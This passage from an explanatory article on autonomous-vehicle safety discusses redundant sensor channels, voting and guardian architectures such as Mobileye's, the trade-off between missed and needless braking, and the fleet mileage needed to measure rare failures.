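Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, does not clearly belong to any of these camps. The standard does not require a separate stopping system, because it leaves the architecture open. But *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, which he co-wrote, argues that a car without a driver must also enforce its own operating limits and comply with legal and ethical constraints. A car that regularly drove past stopped school buses would fail these requirements even if its average crash rate were low.

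### Can perception be independent?

A separate stopping system helps only if it can detect what the driving policy missed. An example in the BMW-derived framework shows how much independent errors can reduce the testing needed. Three sensor channels miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if at least two channels detect the pedestrian. If the errors are independent, the framework's formula gives a combined failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

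The reduction in testing is larger for the target of one failure in two million. If the channels' errors are independent, each channel can miss about one obstacle in 2,450 and the system will still meet the target. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 7,300 flawless encounters per channel, compared with six million for the complete car.

But those 7,300 encounters cannot show that the channels are independent. A shared cause that made two of them fail together once in two million encounters would use up the entire failure allowance, and testers would almost certainly never see it. Heavy spray, for example, could affect a camera and a lidar at once. The developer therefore has to argue for independence mainly from the design. The framework recommends different types of sensor and a separate training set for each channel.

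Mobileye goes further and is developing two complete perception systems. Its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes one fleet of test cars that drives with only cameras and another that drives with only radar and lidar. The car with the misted camera needs a second system of this kind, but such a system would help less with a police officer's hand signal, because radar and lidar convey much less of what a gesture means than cameras do.

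A two-out-of-three vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but three proposed paths may all differ, leaving no majority. Slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe Mobileye's alternative, in which a primary system proposes an answer, a guardian accepts or rejects it, and a fallback supplies another if it is rejected. The combination fails only if at least two of the three are wrong. If each is wrong independently once in 1,000 decisions, this happens at most about three times in a million. The guardian only has to recognise a bad answer, but for a stopping place that may be nearly as hard as choosing a good one.

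The slides also argue against feeding all the sensors into a single network. In a simplified mathematical example, a jointly trained network learns quickly from the easy sensors but takes very long to benefit from the hard one, so its error stays near that of a single sensor. Combining separately trained networks by vote gives a much lower error. The example assumes that sensor errors are independent, so it shows how joint training can waste that independence, but not that real sensors' errors are independent.

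### The price of needless stops

Every rule for combining sensors trades missed stops against needless ones. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports Mobileye's calculation that letting any one of three sensors trigger braking would triple the chance of unnecessary braking. The table below assumes that each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000 and falsely detects an obstacle in one clear scene in 1,000, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

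| The car brakes when | Obstacles missed | Clear scenes with needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor requests it | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| Two of three request it | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three request it | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Clear scenes far outnumber obstacles, which weakens the apparent case for the vote. If a car assesses a new scene every ten seconds, three needless stops per million scenes amount to about one every 930 hours of driving. The 4,000-car fleet would have about 52 a day.

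People who favour a separate stopping system tend to accept this drawback. *SafetyNet* gives a rough idea of its size, reporting that passive behaviour, in which the car drives too cautiously, rose by 29.5 per cent with the fallback layer. Sudden braking became much rarer in the same tests, so a cautious layer does not necessarily make sudden stops more common. Passive driving would mostly harm other traffic, and a test that counts only the car's own collisions would miss that harm.

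Mobileye argues that society has to decide how much caution it wants. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest vehicle would crawl in case a child ran out, which no human driver does. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules express the choice as numbers that a regulator could set, such as how hard a car may assume others will brake. A policy trained on human driving also has a level of caution, but nobody has written it down, and retraining can change it.

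The BMW-derived framework treats needless braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement and integrity level. A developer who reduces missed stops in one rare scenario therefore also has to count the extra needless braking throughout every drive.

### Can anyone measure rare failures?

The three camps also disagree about how much more data will help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua doubt that systems can learn rare cases from data alone. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they write that end-to-end systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements. In a companion essay, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they argue that scaling is useful but too slow for reaching very low error rates in rare, safety-critical scenarios. Mobileye sells the alternative, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the sample sizes above give the conclusion some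 support, because a failure that happens once in 100 million hours provides few examples for training or testing.

How much driving a company needs depends on which failure it wants to measure. In the BMW-derived example, human drivers cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better, a company would need 20 million hours without such an injury, which the 4,000-car fleet would drive in about 14 months. Human drivers cause deaths at a rate of only 10⁻⁸ per hour, so showing the same for deaths would take the fleet 17 years. A company with a large fleet can therefore measure its rate of serious injuries, provided its software does not change too much in the meantime, but it would struggle to measure a single rare cause of them.

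Stops are more frequent than injuries. BMW's framework describes a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet and can switch the system off on stretches of road where the manoeuvres cluster. If cars in the larger fleet stopped in a bad place once per 10,000 hours of driving, the operator would see about five cases a day. If a new software version doubled that number, the operator would notice within a week or two, long before anyone could detect a change in the injury rate. But counting these stops requires a definition of a bad place, which the rules leave largely to the manufacturer.
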